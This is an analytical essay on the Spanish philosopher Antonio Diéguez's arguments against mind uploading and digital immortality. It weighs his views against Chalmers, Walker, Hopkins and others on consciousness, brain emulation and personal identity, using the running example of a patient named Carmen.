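# Antonio Diéguez's critique of mind uploading and digital immortality

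## Mind uploading and what Diéguez disputes about it

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for moving a person's mind from the brain to a machine so that the person survives there. Nobody has done it or come close. Its main supporters are transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. A mind on a computer would not age and could move to new hardware when the old wore out, so some transhumanists see uploading as a way to achieve digital immortality, an unlimited life inside a machine. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez thinks this hope is probably mistaken. He argues that, on most philosophical accounts of what makes someone the same person over time, the procedure would amount to the death of whoever underwent it, even if the machine worked perfectly.

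Diéguez is professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Málaga. According to a CV on the University of Zaragoza's website, he has held his chair since May 2010 and works on philosophy of biology, philosophy of science and transhumanism. He was president of the Ibero-American Association of Philosophy of Biology until September 2015, according to *Antonio Diéguez*, the author page of his publisher, Herder. He also knows some of the people he criticises. Echeverría (2021), reviewing his two books on transhumanism, describes the research year he spent at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, one floor above the Future of Humanity Institute, which the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. While there, Diéguez talked at length with Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg, both prominent advocates of human enhancement. Since September 2024 he and Manuel Arias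 Maldonado have led a four-year project at the University of Málaga on existential risks, technology and politics.

Diéguez has been writing about uploading for more than two decades. *Milenarismo tecnológico* (2001), an article about predictions that intelligent robots will displace people, contains an early form of his objection. He remarks there that many would think an eternal life of this sort belongs to one's copies and not to oneself. The book *Transhumanismo* (2017) has a section on the subject, "A chat with my immortal copies". In the essay *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?* (2019), or "Can we defeat death?", he compares uploading with biological ways of prolonging life. The article *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos* (2020) lists thirteen assumptions he finds behind much transhumanist writing, including that the mind can do without the biological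 body. A second book, *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate bodies", 2021), collects his recent articles.

Diéguez treats uploading most fully in a journal paper, *El volcado de la mente en la máquina* (2022), which tests it against seven accounts of personal identity. His view has not softened since. In Catalán's interview with him, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, published in the magazine *Telos* in November 2025, he called uploading science fiction and predicted that it would remain so. His essay *El apocalipsis* (January 2026) is about the revival of end-times stories in Silicon Valley and elsewhere.

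### Emulating a brain and keeping a person

Uploading is easy to confuse with whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of an entire brain. Diéguez gives the example of the attempt to model the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers could finish that model without deciding whether the worm now lived in the computer.

With a human patient the difference becomes serious. Imagine Carmen, who is sixty-eight and has an incurable illness, and a clinic that can copy brains. If the clinic promises only an emulation, it has kept its promise once the model works as her brain worked: it recognises her brother's voice, it dreads flying, it tells her stories in her order. If the clinic promises an upload, it owes her two further things. The model has to be conscious, and it has to be Carmen. Diéguez takes this standard from the philosopher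 David Chalmers, and by that standard a flawless emulation can be a failed upload. (In practice he also uses the word for the procedure itself, whatever the outcome. Otherwise his thesis that uploading would be a kind of death would contradict itself.)

In Diéguez's description, the clinic would copy Carmen's connectome (the full map of the connections between her neurons) and the details of every synapse, then run the copy. He asks in passing what exactly a "transfer" of the mind would transfer. He also points out that a clinic able to make one copy could in principle make several.

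Chalmers distinguishes three ways of uploading a mind. In a destructive upload, the clinic destroys Carmen's brain as it copies her mind. In a non-destructive upload, the clinic copies the structure of her brain and the information in it but leaves the original intact, so Carmen could afterwards talk to the machine. In a gradual upload, tiny devices learn exactly how each neuron behaves and replace the neurons one by one, until no biological neuron is left. In a variant of gradual uploading, a computer connected to her brain takes over the function of each neuron in turn.

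Diéguez finds this classification odd because a gradual upload can fall under either of the other two headings. If the clinic discards each neuron as it goes, the procedure is slow but still destructive. But the clinic might keep the old neurons and rejoin them to rebuild Carmen's original brain, though he admits this is a remote possibility. The clinic might also copy her neuron by neuron without removing anything. The three labels mix how fast the copying goes with whether the original brain still exists at the end.

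He does not press the complaint, and for his purposes he accepts Chalmers's view that gradual, destructive uploading gives the person the best chance of surviving. He also repeats Chalmers's caveat that a gradual upload completed in minutes or seconds would probably differ very little from an instantaneous one. But the complaint seems to deserve more weight than he gives it. If the clinic did rebuild the old brain, there would be two candidates for being Carmen, and the case for the machine being her would look weaker, although nothing about the machine or its history had changed. Anyone who relies on gradual replacement has to explain why the fate of the discarded cells should or should not matter so much.

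### Three claims, two of them conceded

What does a believer in uploading have to believe? Diéguez borrows a list from the philosopher Mark Walker, and treats it as a minimum:

1. Computers can support the properties that make up personal identity, such as thought and consciousness.
2. It is possible to capture enough information to emulate the important properties of an individual human being.
3. It is possible to survive the uploading process.

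Uploading needs all of them, so a critic has to refute only one. Diéguez has doubts about the first two. Many philosophers deny that the mind is a kind of software that would run equally well on any material, and a living brain contains an enormous amount of detail. In the 2022 paper he nevertheless grants both for the sake of argument, leaving only the third in question. He supposes that some future technology has produced a functional equivalent of a person's brain, conscious and in full command of its faculties, so that Carmen's machine thinks and remembers her childhood.

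This is a good way to argue, because a defender of uploading cannot reply that computers will get faster, or that silicon may turn out to support consciousness. Diéguez has already allowed for both. He should therefore not appeal to those doubts again, but he does when he discusses gradual uploading, where he worries that replacing the neurons one at a time might also destroy the patient's consciousness little by little. That is a doubt about the first claim, and a reader who takes the concession at face value can set it aside.

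Walker writes of surviving, which Diéguez treats as a question of whether personal identity continues. He acknowledges that not everyone will accept this. The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological continuity, the persistence of linked chains of memory, character and intention, and that identity is secondary. Diéguez thinks Parfit's case has some force but has persuaded few people. He says most people who have written on the subject believe that if the survivor is not me in some strong sense, I have died.

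### The sense of "same person" at issue

In ordinary speech, "the same" has at least three meanings, and much of the appeal of uploading depends on shifting from one to another.

Numerical identity is being one and the same thing over time. A bicycle with new tyres and new paint is numerically the same bicycle its owner bought ten years ago, even though it looks different. A pensioner is numerically the same person as the six-year-old in her first school photograph. Qualitative identity is exact similarity. Two new bicycles of the same model may be alike in every respect, but they are still two bicycles. Each kind of identity can therefore hold without the other.

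Narrative identity is a separate concept, which Diéguez, following the philosopher David DeGrazia among others, describes as the answer to the question "Who am I?" The answer covers how people have made themselves what they are and the picture of themselves they have formed along the way. A nurse who leaves the hospital at fifty to become a potter may say she is no longer the same person. She means that her story has changed direction. She is still the same individual, and she keeps the pension she earned as a nurse.

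Diéguez asks whether an uploaded mind would be numerically identical to the original, that is, the same individual. He argues that a copy could match the original in all its qualities and in its whole organisation and still not be the same individual, because it would be a second thing. Suppose Carmen's mind were uploaded to a machine, and her brother talked to it for a week and found it exactly like her. That would be evidence of qualitative identity, but it would leave open whether his sister was alive.

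Some philosophers hold that a coherent life story is what makes someone numerically the same person over time, so Diéguez includes narrative continuity among his seven candidate criteria for personal identity.

### A critic who accepts enhancement

Diéguez opposes mind uploading but does not reject all technological changes to human nature. In the 2020 article he assumes that total permissiveness and total prohibition are equally undesirable. He argues that human beings descend from other animals and will go on changing, and that nothing in them is immutable or completely exclusive to them. He applies this to reason too, because great apes also solve problems by inferences analogous to human ones. He therefore sees no reason in principle to keep the species in its present state or to refuse changes that people judge desirable. In his view, even editing human genes can promote human dignity,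 provided that it leaves the individual better able to act autonomously and does not turn him or her into an instrument.

He opposes a market in enhancements just as firmly. He told Catalán that those who could pay would get access first, and that an economic elite would turn its wealth into a biological advantage. He wants enhancements regulated by criteria that society agrees on and can revise, since nobody can know the moral ideals of future generations.

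Diéguez replaces a fixed essence with a standard drawn from José Ortega y Gasset, the Spanish philosopher of technology who taught that man has no nature, only a history. For Ortega, each person has to invent a project for his or her own life, and well-being depends on that project. Labrador Montero (2018), in a review of *Transhumanismo*, reads Diéguez as judging any proposed enhancement by whether it serves well-being in this sense, and as supporting moderate changes but none so radical as to leave the human species behind. According to Gutierro Carrasco (2018), in another review of the book, the one trait Diéguez would always keep is the capacity to understand and evaluate moral norms.

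Serra Olivero (2019), also reviewing *Transhumanismo*, is therefore misleading in placing Diéguez in a "bioconservative" camp, the transhumanists' name for people who want human beings to stay as they are. The same review reports that Diéguez considers the appeal to a human essence a weak reply to transhumanism. He is closer to the transhumanists on this question and credits them with making the point well. He also calls the choice between transhumanists and bioconservatives a false dichotomy.

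He also does not endorse the argument that death gives life its meaning. On this view, a person with endless time could postpone every decision, and repetition would spoil every pleasure. The Italian philosopher Davide Sisto goes further and compares death to a sculptor that carves one definite individual out of all the lives someone might have led. In the 2019 essay, Diéguez says it is not at all clear to him that such criticisms are right. He does have reservations about endless life. Gutierro Carrasco reports that in the 2017 book Diéguez says there would never again be a first time to read *Don Quixote*, and that a mind that had seen everything would probably grow less creative. These doubts about whether an endless life would be good are separate from his argument that uploading would not give Carmen one.

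Diéguez is not hostile to longer lives either, and does not rule out radical life extension in the distant future. His 2019 essay reviews the biology with some sympathy: Juan Carlos Izpisúa's team had lengthened the lives of mice with premature ageing by 30 per cent, the Greenland shark can live for four hundred years, and if ageing depends on contingent biological mechanisms, medicine might one day control them. But he denies that present research justifies expecting permanent youth, and cites a forecast in *The Lancet* of only 4.4 more years of life by 2040. He writes that uploading involves even more difficulties, beginning with the idea of the mind on which it depends.

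## Could a mind exist without its biological body?

Diéguez grants for the sake of argument that a machine could think and feel, but he doubts it. Supporters of uploading rely on substrate independence, the claim that a mind can run on any material with the right organisation, living or not. If the claim is false, the clinic could copy Carmen's brain down to the last synapse and still produce a machine with no experiences.

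### The argument for substrate independence

The argument usually starts from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for a functionalist, is the state that injury tends to bring about and that in turn produces distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Nothing in that description mentions nerve cells. Set out in full, the reasoning runs:

1. What makes something a particular mental state is its causal role between inputs, other mental states and behaviour.
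2. Different materials can play the same causal role.
3. So beliefs, memories and desires can exist in anything with the right causal organisation.
4. Conscious experience also goes with the organisation: two systems organised alike in fine enough detail have the same experiences.
5. A computer could have the same fine-grained organisation as a human brain.
6. So a computer could have a human mind, including its experiences.

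Step 4 comes from Chalmers (2014), who argues in *Mind Uploading* that consciousness is an organisational invariant, a property shared by all systems with the same pattern of causal organisation. Computing is such a property because a simulated computer really does compute, whereas wetness is not, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Much of the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like computing or wetness.

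He had defended the principle at length in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where he also defines "organisation". Specifying a system's organisation means listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the states of all the components and on outside input. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

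Diéguez says that step 4 merely restates the functionalism of Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, though he adds that a dualist could hold something similar. But Chalmers's principle differs from functionalism more than this suggests. Chalmers accepts that a being organised exactly like Carmen but without experiences is coherently imaginable, and that this may refute the strict functionalist view that experiences are identical to functional states. He claims only that, under the natural laws of the actual world, a being with Carmen's organisation would have her experiences. Refuting strict functionalism would therefore not refute his principle.

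### Replacing Carmen's neurons

Chalmers's main support for the principle is a thought experiment. Suppose the clinic replaces one of Carmen's neurons with a silicon chip. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and the transducers convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals. The rest of her brain works as before. The clinic then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The clinic continues until no neurons are left. Throughout, the system stays connected to a body, and Carmen behaves as she would have with her neurons intact.

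If the all-silicon Carmen feels nothing, contrary to Chalmers's view, her consciousness must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took her from a full mental life to none, and the clinic could switch her experience on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

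If her consciousness faded instead, at some stage she would be only dimly conscious. At a basketball game, she would exclaim at the bright red shirts while seeing a washed-out pink, and complain of a throbbing headache while feeling the mildest twinge. She would be attentive and reason as well as ever, yet be wrong about almost everything she was experiencing. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that her experience would not fade.

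Chalmers does not call this argument a proof. It assumes that a rational person cannot be massively mistaken about her own experience. Some blind patients do insist that they can see, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Carmen's is not. In his second version, the clinic installs a silicon backup for part of her brain and switches between the two circuits. If silicon gave her a different experience of colour, her experience would alternate between red and blue without her noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010) does not find that absurd. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, he argues that introspection could well miss a real change if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. This seems a fair reply, because some of Chalmers's opponents can accept that such changes would go unnoticed, as he has shown they must.

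Step 5 needs separate support. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons, glia and the like were conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent anything else from having the required organisation. Chalmers agrees that if silicon could not do a neuron's job, silicon copies would be impossible but his principle would still hold. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about consciousness and still think uploading is hopeless.

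### Fading without any change in behaviour

Diéguez writes that if consciousness is a biological product, a patient who uploaded gradually might slowly become a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no experiences. He compares gradual uploading to hair loss, in which a man eventually goes bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald.

Chalmers allows that consciousness could come in degrees, so the comparison with hair loss does not answer him. His difficulty is that Carmen, halfway through losing her consciousness, would sincerely report that nothing had changed, whereas a man losing his hair can see it in the mirror.

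The American philosopher John Searle, who holds that consciousness is biological, imagined a patient who does notice the change as chips replace his neurons. The patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would need some physical basis, and that none is available. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle is unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips.

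If consciousness did fade, no test of behaviour could reveal it, as Diéguez recognises, because a zombie would also say that it was conscious. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people would think, but their confidence would be poor evidence, since the friends and relatives would behave the same way whether or not their consciousness had faded.

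Diéguez says that to accept the zombie scenario, we have to assume that consciousness is not an epiphenomenon, a by-product of brain activity with no effects of its own. This seems backwards. If Carmen's consciousness faded while her behaviour stayed exactly the same, then her consciousness was not needed for the behaviour, as an epiphenomenalist would expect. This would not prove epiphenomenalism, because consciousness might have influenced behaviour in her living brain and the chips might produce the same behaviour by other means, as a mechanical pump can take over from a heart. Still, the scenario fits the view that consciousness has no effects, which his proviso rules out. Perhaps he meant that losing consciousness would matter only if consciousness had effects, but that is doubtful too, since a headache with no effects would still hurt.

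### The software picture and the unwanted body

Diéguez's most general objection is to the picture of the mind as software. In the 2019 essay, he calls it far from evident and says that it has attracted many criticisms from scientists and philosophers. That is true, but disagreement among experts is a reason to doubt the picture, not enough to show that it is wrong. The experts are also hard to sort into sides. In the 2022 paper, he lists Fodor both as a defender of functionalism and, citing a later book on the limits of computational psychology, among those who regard consciousness as typically biological.

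In the 2020 article, Diéguez goes further into the background assumptions, several of which concern life, mind and body. He says many transhumanists see organisms as machines that differ from manufactured ones mainly in being based on carbon chemistry. On this view, if consciousness emerged from complex organisation in organisms, it could emerge the same way in manufactured machines. Many also describe life and mind as information. He cites the geneticist Craig Venter, who holds that life is a digital information system encoded in the genome and can be teleported, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to copy their minds into computers.

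The other two assumptions are about worth. One is that the value of a human being and the meaning of a human life do not depend on the material that supports them, so replacing flesh with something stronger would lose nothing and might gain a good deal. Diéguez objects that this separates the mind from the body in a way that conflicts with much contemporary science and philosophy. The other is that the body, with its diseases and eventual death, is a burden to shed as soon as possible. He calls this a secular version of an old idea from Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that saw the material world as a prison for the spirit. The title of his book *Cuerpos inadecuados* refers to the same view. According to Quer (2022), in *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados. El desafío transhumanista a la filosofía*, Diéguez describes transhumanism there as the conviction that human beings are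 housed in an inadequate support, their own bodies, which technology can perfect.

Diéguez says that not every transhumanist accepts all the assumptions on the list. He thinks the assumptions are less clear than people suppose, or have met serious criticism, and deserve more discussion, but he says he is not calling them completely false.

The caution is justified, because uploading does not depend on all of them. It requires that a mind can exist without carbon chemistry and that the right organisation is enough for one, but not that anyone feel contempt for the body. Carmen might love gardening and her own hands, and choose the clinic only because her body is about to fail. The Gnostic comparison may accurately describe some enthusiasts' motives, but it has no bearing on whether the machine would be conscious.

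### A copied brain and its circumstance

A more specific objection comes from theories of the embodied mind, according to which mental life depends on the whole body and its interactions with its surroundings. Diéguez takes it largely from the Spanish philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla, who borrows the word "circumstance" from Ortega. Ortega used it for the world in which a person has to live, and thought the person inseparable from it. The clinic would therefore have to copy Carmen's brain and also reconstruct the way it interacts with her body and its environment.

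*Your mind will never be uploaded to a computer*, a Mapping Ignorance essay in English that closely matches the passages Diéguez quotes, asks whether an uploaded person would feel hot or cold once a clinic had started the program. It suggests that without any contact with a physical world, such a mind could at most have something like our dreams. In *¿Es realmente accesorio el cuerpo?*, Ostiz Blanco (2020) distinguishes remembering that one learned to ride a bicycle from being able to ride one, and asks whether a computer with no nerves, muscles or bones could have that bodily skill.

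The clinic might supply a simulated body and surroundings. Chalmers's perfect upload already has artificial eyes, ears and limbs, and lives in either the ordinary world or a virtual one. Such a machine could feel cold and wobble on a virtual bicycle. Mapping Ignorance considers the same answer and objects that a realistic experience would require simulating the whole universe, or something equally complex. That requirement seems too strong, because Carmen has never perceived most of the universe, and a convincing flat, garden and brother would provide much of the realism she needs. The inside of her body is harder to simulate. If hunger, hormones and heartbeat shape how she thinks and feels, the clinic has to model them too, which makes the job much bigger.

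Having to simulate the body as well would make uploading harder, but not impossible. To rule it out in principle, Diéguez would have to say that feeling anything requires a living body, which is a claim about what consciousness is made of. The Mapping Ignorance essay notes that a perfect electronic copy of an organism would not digest anything, but it leaves open whether thinking is like digestion in this respect.

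Diéguez has a good point against the more ambitious transhumanists. If the embodied view is right, he says, a change of body necessarily brings a change of mind. He illustrates this with the film *RoboCop*, in which the cyborg has little to do with the murdered policeman Alex Murphy, though he admits that the film's engineers also erase Murphy's memory, which weakens the example. A faithful simulation of Carmen's own body would avoid the change, but it would include her bad knee, and each improvement the clinic made would leave her less sure of keeping her old mind.

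Diéguez also appeals to the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers himself defended with the philosopher Andy Clark. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Because the notebook plays the same role in guiding what he does, they count it as part of his mind. Diéguez infers that his own mind includes his body and some of the things around him, all of which would change radically after an upload.

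The extended mind thesis helps Diéguez's opponents more than it helps him. It does imply that a scan of Carmen's brain would leave out part of her mind, such as the diary she consults every morning, but the clinic could give the machine the diary. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of what it does, even though it is made of paper. Anyone who accepts their argument accepts that something lifeless can be part of a mind. Diéguez therefore cannot use the thesis to show that minds need living material, although it does not follow that something lifeless could be conscious, since Otto's notebook stores beliefs but feels nothing.

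### Does consciousness require life?

The objection that would really damage substrate independence is that consciousness depends on being alive, a view philosophers call biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, whose author had previously thought the view poorly motivated, calls Seth's article probably the most developed case for it.

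Life might contribute to a mind through the ways organisms maintain themselves, regulate their internal conditions, and sense and feel the state of their own bodies. It might also contribute through the way brains compute. On an ordinary computer the program is separate from the hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports Milinkovic and Aru's view that the two cannot be separated in a brain, because its physical organisation constitutes the computation rather than merely carrying it out. Consciousness may then need a biological style of computing, which ties together processes at different scales and depends on how the system uses energy.

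Recent AI has drawn some people towards the biological view. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) says that AI systems now reproduce human abilities, and arguably pass the Turing test, without being conscious, and that this has weakened confidence in computational theories. This is weak evidence against Chalmers, because those systems resemble people in what they produce, and nobody built them by copying the organisation of a brain neuron by neuron. The argument also assumes that they are not conscious.

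Seth's critics have a stronger reply. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that Seth identifies non-computational features of the brain that could matter, but gives no strong evidence that they are essential. Chalmers had made a similar point about biological theories in general, writing that we have no idea how either silicon or neurons could be conscious.

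Seth also allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive, and his allies Milinkovic and Aru do not restrict consciousness to carbon. *From cacophony to hierarchy* therefore suggests that biological naturalism can count as a kind of functionalism that requires the functions of an organism. But this would not give transhumanists the attraction of digital immortality, which is moving a mind to new hardware whenever the old wears out. If Carmen's mind could exist only in an artificial organism whose computing was inseparable from its material, the clinic could not simply transfer her. So Diéguez could be wrong that minds must be biological and still be right about minds on ordinary computers. Neither side can settle the matter at present.

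### How far emulation has got

Even if a computer could in principle have a mind, someone would have to build the copy. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, since 1986. Yet Diéguez reported in 2022 that nobody had fully simulated its nervous system, despite occasional claims to the contrary. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and an estimated 150 trillion synapses, which keep changing. It also has nearly as many glial cells as neurons, and the neurons could not work without them. Chalmers would replace the glia too if they turned out to matter, so they make the copy harder to build but don't affect his principle.

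Diéguez thinks the data for one brain would far exceed the capacity of any computer foreseeable with current technology. This is hard to accept as a claim about storage, because 150 trillion synapses at a hundred bytes each come to 15 petabytes, which large data centres already hold. A model that tracked individual molecules would need far more, but nobody knows whether that level of detail is necessary.

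Mapping Ignorance raises two problems with uploading. The first is scanning. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about a billion synapses, and there is no realistic way to record them all in molecular detail in a living brain. (A destructive upload would avoid part of this problem, since the clinic could slice a frozen brain.) The second is what the essay calls the code problem. Even with a complete record, we would not know how a brain turns it into memories and decisions, like someone with a music CD and no software to play it. A defender can reply that an emulator needs only the rules by which each cell responds to the others, not a translation of brain activity into thoughts. But even those rules are hard to work out. Decades with a complete wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans were not enough to find them.

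In setting out Zamora Bonilla's case, Diéguez adds that even a small percentage of error in the copying would produce something that worked very differently from the original brain. An error of one per cent would affect 1.5 trillion synapses. But people usually remain recognisable even though their brains lose cells and undergo fevers, alcohol and minor knocks. Scattered errors might therefore do little harm, though misreading every synapse of one type might ruin the copy. Diéguez gives no figure for how much error a brain could tolerate. He also quotes Zamora Bonilla's remark that an exact replica of a scanned brain is beyond any possible technology. In the English essay, the matching remark is about growing a new living brain to receive the scan, not running a model on a computer.

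Researchers have since mapped much larger nervous systems than the worm's. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model with highly simplified neurons, which correctly predicted which real neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The fly model suggests that wiring can reveal more about function than people had feared after the work on the worm. But predicting how a fly starts to feed is far from reproducing everything its brain does, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons.

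In 2025 Diéguez told Catalán that uploading was science fiction and would remain so, unlike brain–machine interfaces, which already help severely paralysed patients to communicate. It is reasonable to call uploading science fiction today, but he gave no argument that it would remain so. The practical obstacles cannot establish this, because they show only how much remains to be done. His prediction is also hard to reconcile with his more cautious view in 2019, when he wrote that one could speculate at most about the next ten or twenty years. He thought then that superintelligent machines with many human minds in their memory might exist in five hundred or a thousand years.

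## Would the uploaded mind be the same person?

Chalmers agrees with Diéguez that being conscious and remembering Carmen's whole life would not be enough to make the machine Carmen. He imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself, who therefore has the same organisation and the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So personal identity does not depend on organisation alone, even if consciousness does. For the machine to be Carmen, it would need some further connection with her, and philosophers disagree about what that connection would have to be.

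Diéguez tests uploading against seven accounts of personal identity. He doesn't say who defends the accounts based on life, narrative and the soul, but Asla (2017), in *Transferencia de la mente (Mind up-loading)*, lists Eric Olson, Marya Schechtman and Richard Swinburne, respectively, among their defenders.

| What has to continue | A defender | Could the machine be Carmen? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
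| Her body, or at least her brain | John Searle | No | An artificial body replaces the living one |
| Her psychology: later memories, character and abilities inherit from earlier ones | John Locke, who considered only memory | Possibly | It depends on the procedure, and two copies could inherit the same psychology |
| Both her body and her psychology | Massimo Pigliucci | No | Bodily continuity is missing |
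| Her life as an organism, without a break | Eric Olson | No | A non-living thing replaces the organism |
| A coherent story linking the stages of her life | Marya Schechtman | Possibly | The change may be too great for one story to span |
| Her soul | Richard Swinburne | Possibly | A soul might move to a machine, but copying a brain need not bring it along |
| Nothing that anyone can state as an informative rule | Trenton Merricks | Possibly | Without a rule, nobody can exclude a jump from brain to machine |

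The account based on life clearly implies that Carmen doesn't survive if the clinic destroys her body. Diéguez thinks it also counts against uploading if her body stays alive, because he supposes her mind would have left it for the machine. But if the clinic only copies her brain, this is a mistake, because copying a mind doesn't remove it from the head. Carmen would get up from the bed with her life and mind intact. On Olson's view, she would have survived the procedure as she would an X-ray, and the machine would be someone else.

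Carmen can take little comfort from two of the favourable verdicts. Walker points out in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) that someone who believes in souls could accept that a computer might have one and still expect uploading to fail because the clinic scanned only the brain. Merricks's view rules nothing out but gives her no assurance either.

### One copy, two copies and a surviving original

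The psychological account looks the most promising for uploading, and duplication is the main threat to it. Suppose the clinic destroys Carmen's brain while scanning it, then runs the scan on one machine. The machine inherits her memories, her fear of flying and her affection for her brother. If survival requires only psychological continuity, she has survived.

Now suppose a technician starts the same file on two machines, one in Málaga and one in Bilbao. Each inherits exactly what the single machine did. They cannot both be Carmen, because then they would be one and the same, yet the clinic could switch one off and leave the other running. There is also no reason to identify Carmen with one rather than the other. Diéguez concludes that psychological continuity may be necessary for identity but is not sufficient, and notes that some philosophers add a condition that forbids division.

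Oddly, that condition would make Carmen's waking up in Málaga depend on whether somebody pressed a button in Bilbao, even though the Málaga machine would be the same in every detail either way.

In a third case, the clinic leaves her brain intact. Carmen gets up from the bed while the machine starts talking across the corridor. Most people would say that the woman on the bed is Carmen and keeps her flat and her friends. Chalmers turns this reaction into an argument against destructive uploading:

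1. In a non-destructive upload, the machine is not the original person.
2. If it is not the original person in that case, it is not the original person in a destructive upload either.
3. So in a destructive upload, the machine is not the original person.

The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, whom The New Atlantis (2010) describes as a transhumanist himself, defends the second premise with a thought experiment. At a Harvard conference the magazine covered, he asked the audience to imagine a gunman who has copied your mind into another room and is about to shoot you. You might hope to go to sleep here and wake up there. Then the gunman says he was joking and won't shoot, but has made the copy anyway. It now seems obvious that you are not in the other room, yet your relation to the copy is the same as when you were about to be shot. Diéguez quotes Hopkins's remark that destroying the old body is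 a smokescreen. It removes the only person who could report still being in the original body.

According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Hopkins also argues that talk of "transferring" a mind misleads people about what would happen. His point is fair, since moving a file between two disks normally means copying it and then deleting the original.

A defender of uploading can still reject premise 2. On a closest-continuer theory, Carmen survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. That is her living body until the clinic destroys it, and the machine afterwards. Chalmers mentions this reply but adds that some will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on whether a rival exists. Hopkins's story illustrates the objection, because the theory implies that the gunman would send you into the other room by pulling the trigger.

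### Can a person branch?

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat a non-destructive upload as fission, in which two later people continue one earlier person equally well. Carmen would survive as both the woman on the bed and the machine, without being identical to either. He admits this raises awkward questions about rights. If the machine continues her as fully as the woman does, it is hard to say why only the woman should keep the flat.

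*Branching identity* is a bolder form of this reply. Its opponents say that Carmen's stream of consciousness continues in her old body and that a new stream begins in the machine, so the uploaded mind is a copy. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* rejects this and defends a model in which her identity branches, so that it does not belong exclusively to the old body. But the two resulting people are not numerically identical to each other, so anyone who says that both are Carmen must mean something looser than numerical identity, which is what Diéguez is asking about.

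Walker describes a looser relation by distinguishing types from tokens. A text is a type, and each printed copy is a token. Diéguez illustrates this with a man who prints Cervantes's story *Rinconete y Cortadillo*, burns the pages after spilling coffee on them, and prints it again. The second printout is a new token of the same type. Walker thinks the distinction also applies to persons. In his view, the bodily account is right about the token, which dies when the clinic destroys the brain, and the psychological account is right about the type, which can live on in one or more machines.

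He accuses opponents of branching of assuming that only token identity can preserve a person. He also presents them with a dilemma about what happens if the clinic destroys Carmen and makes three identical replicas. If none of them is Carmen, the ban on branching has turned into the bodily account. If exactly one is, the choice of which one is arbitrary. Opponents could weaken the dilemma by saying that Carmen survives as a single replica but not as one of three. This reply has the drawback of making her survival in Málaga depend on a button in Bilbao, as before, but it differs from the bodily account.

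Walker's view explains why the woman on the bed has the better claim to be Carmen: she is the same token and the same type, whereas the machine is only the same type. But he also grants that uploading destroys the token. Diéguez uses "identity" to mean being the same individual, so Walker has conceded Diéguez's conclusion. They still disagree about whether it is enough for the type to survive. Diéguez finds it hard to accept that it is, and objects that this view presupposes that a mind is a pattern that can be stored and moved.

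To show that type survival is worth having, Walker imagines that you will have a stroke within twelve hours and lose many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Powerful aliens offer to make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he has asked would rather the replica survived. He stipulates that you are choosing selfishly, which rules out choosing the replica to spare your family. But this makes the case less useful as evidence, because a purely selfish person would choose the replica only if she already believed its future would in some sense be hers, which is what the example was meant to support.

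Walker has a better case against the bodily account. Suppose scientists discovered that every night, while people slept, alien machines had been vaporising their bodies and putting exact replicas in the beds. The bodily account would then imply that everyone alive was born last night. Walker doubts that anyone would therefore disown their children or hand back their driving licence. People might carry on as before only because they had no better way to live, but it would be strange to insist that they were all wrong about their age.

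### Does each mental state belong to one brain?

Diéguez has a separate argument against those, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who say that a person is a pattern of mental processes. He first set it out in his 2017 book. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A functionalist who is also a materialist holds that each particular mental state is a particular physical state of a particular system.
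2. The physical states of the machine are not the physical states of my brain.
3. So the machine's mental states are not my mental states, even if they form the same pattern.
4. So the machine is not me.

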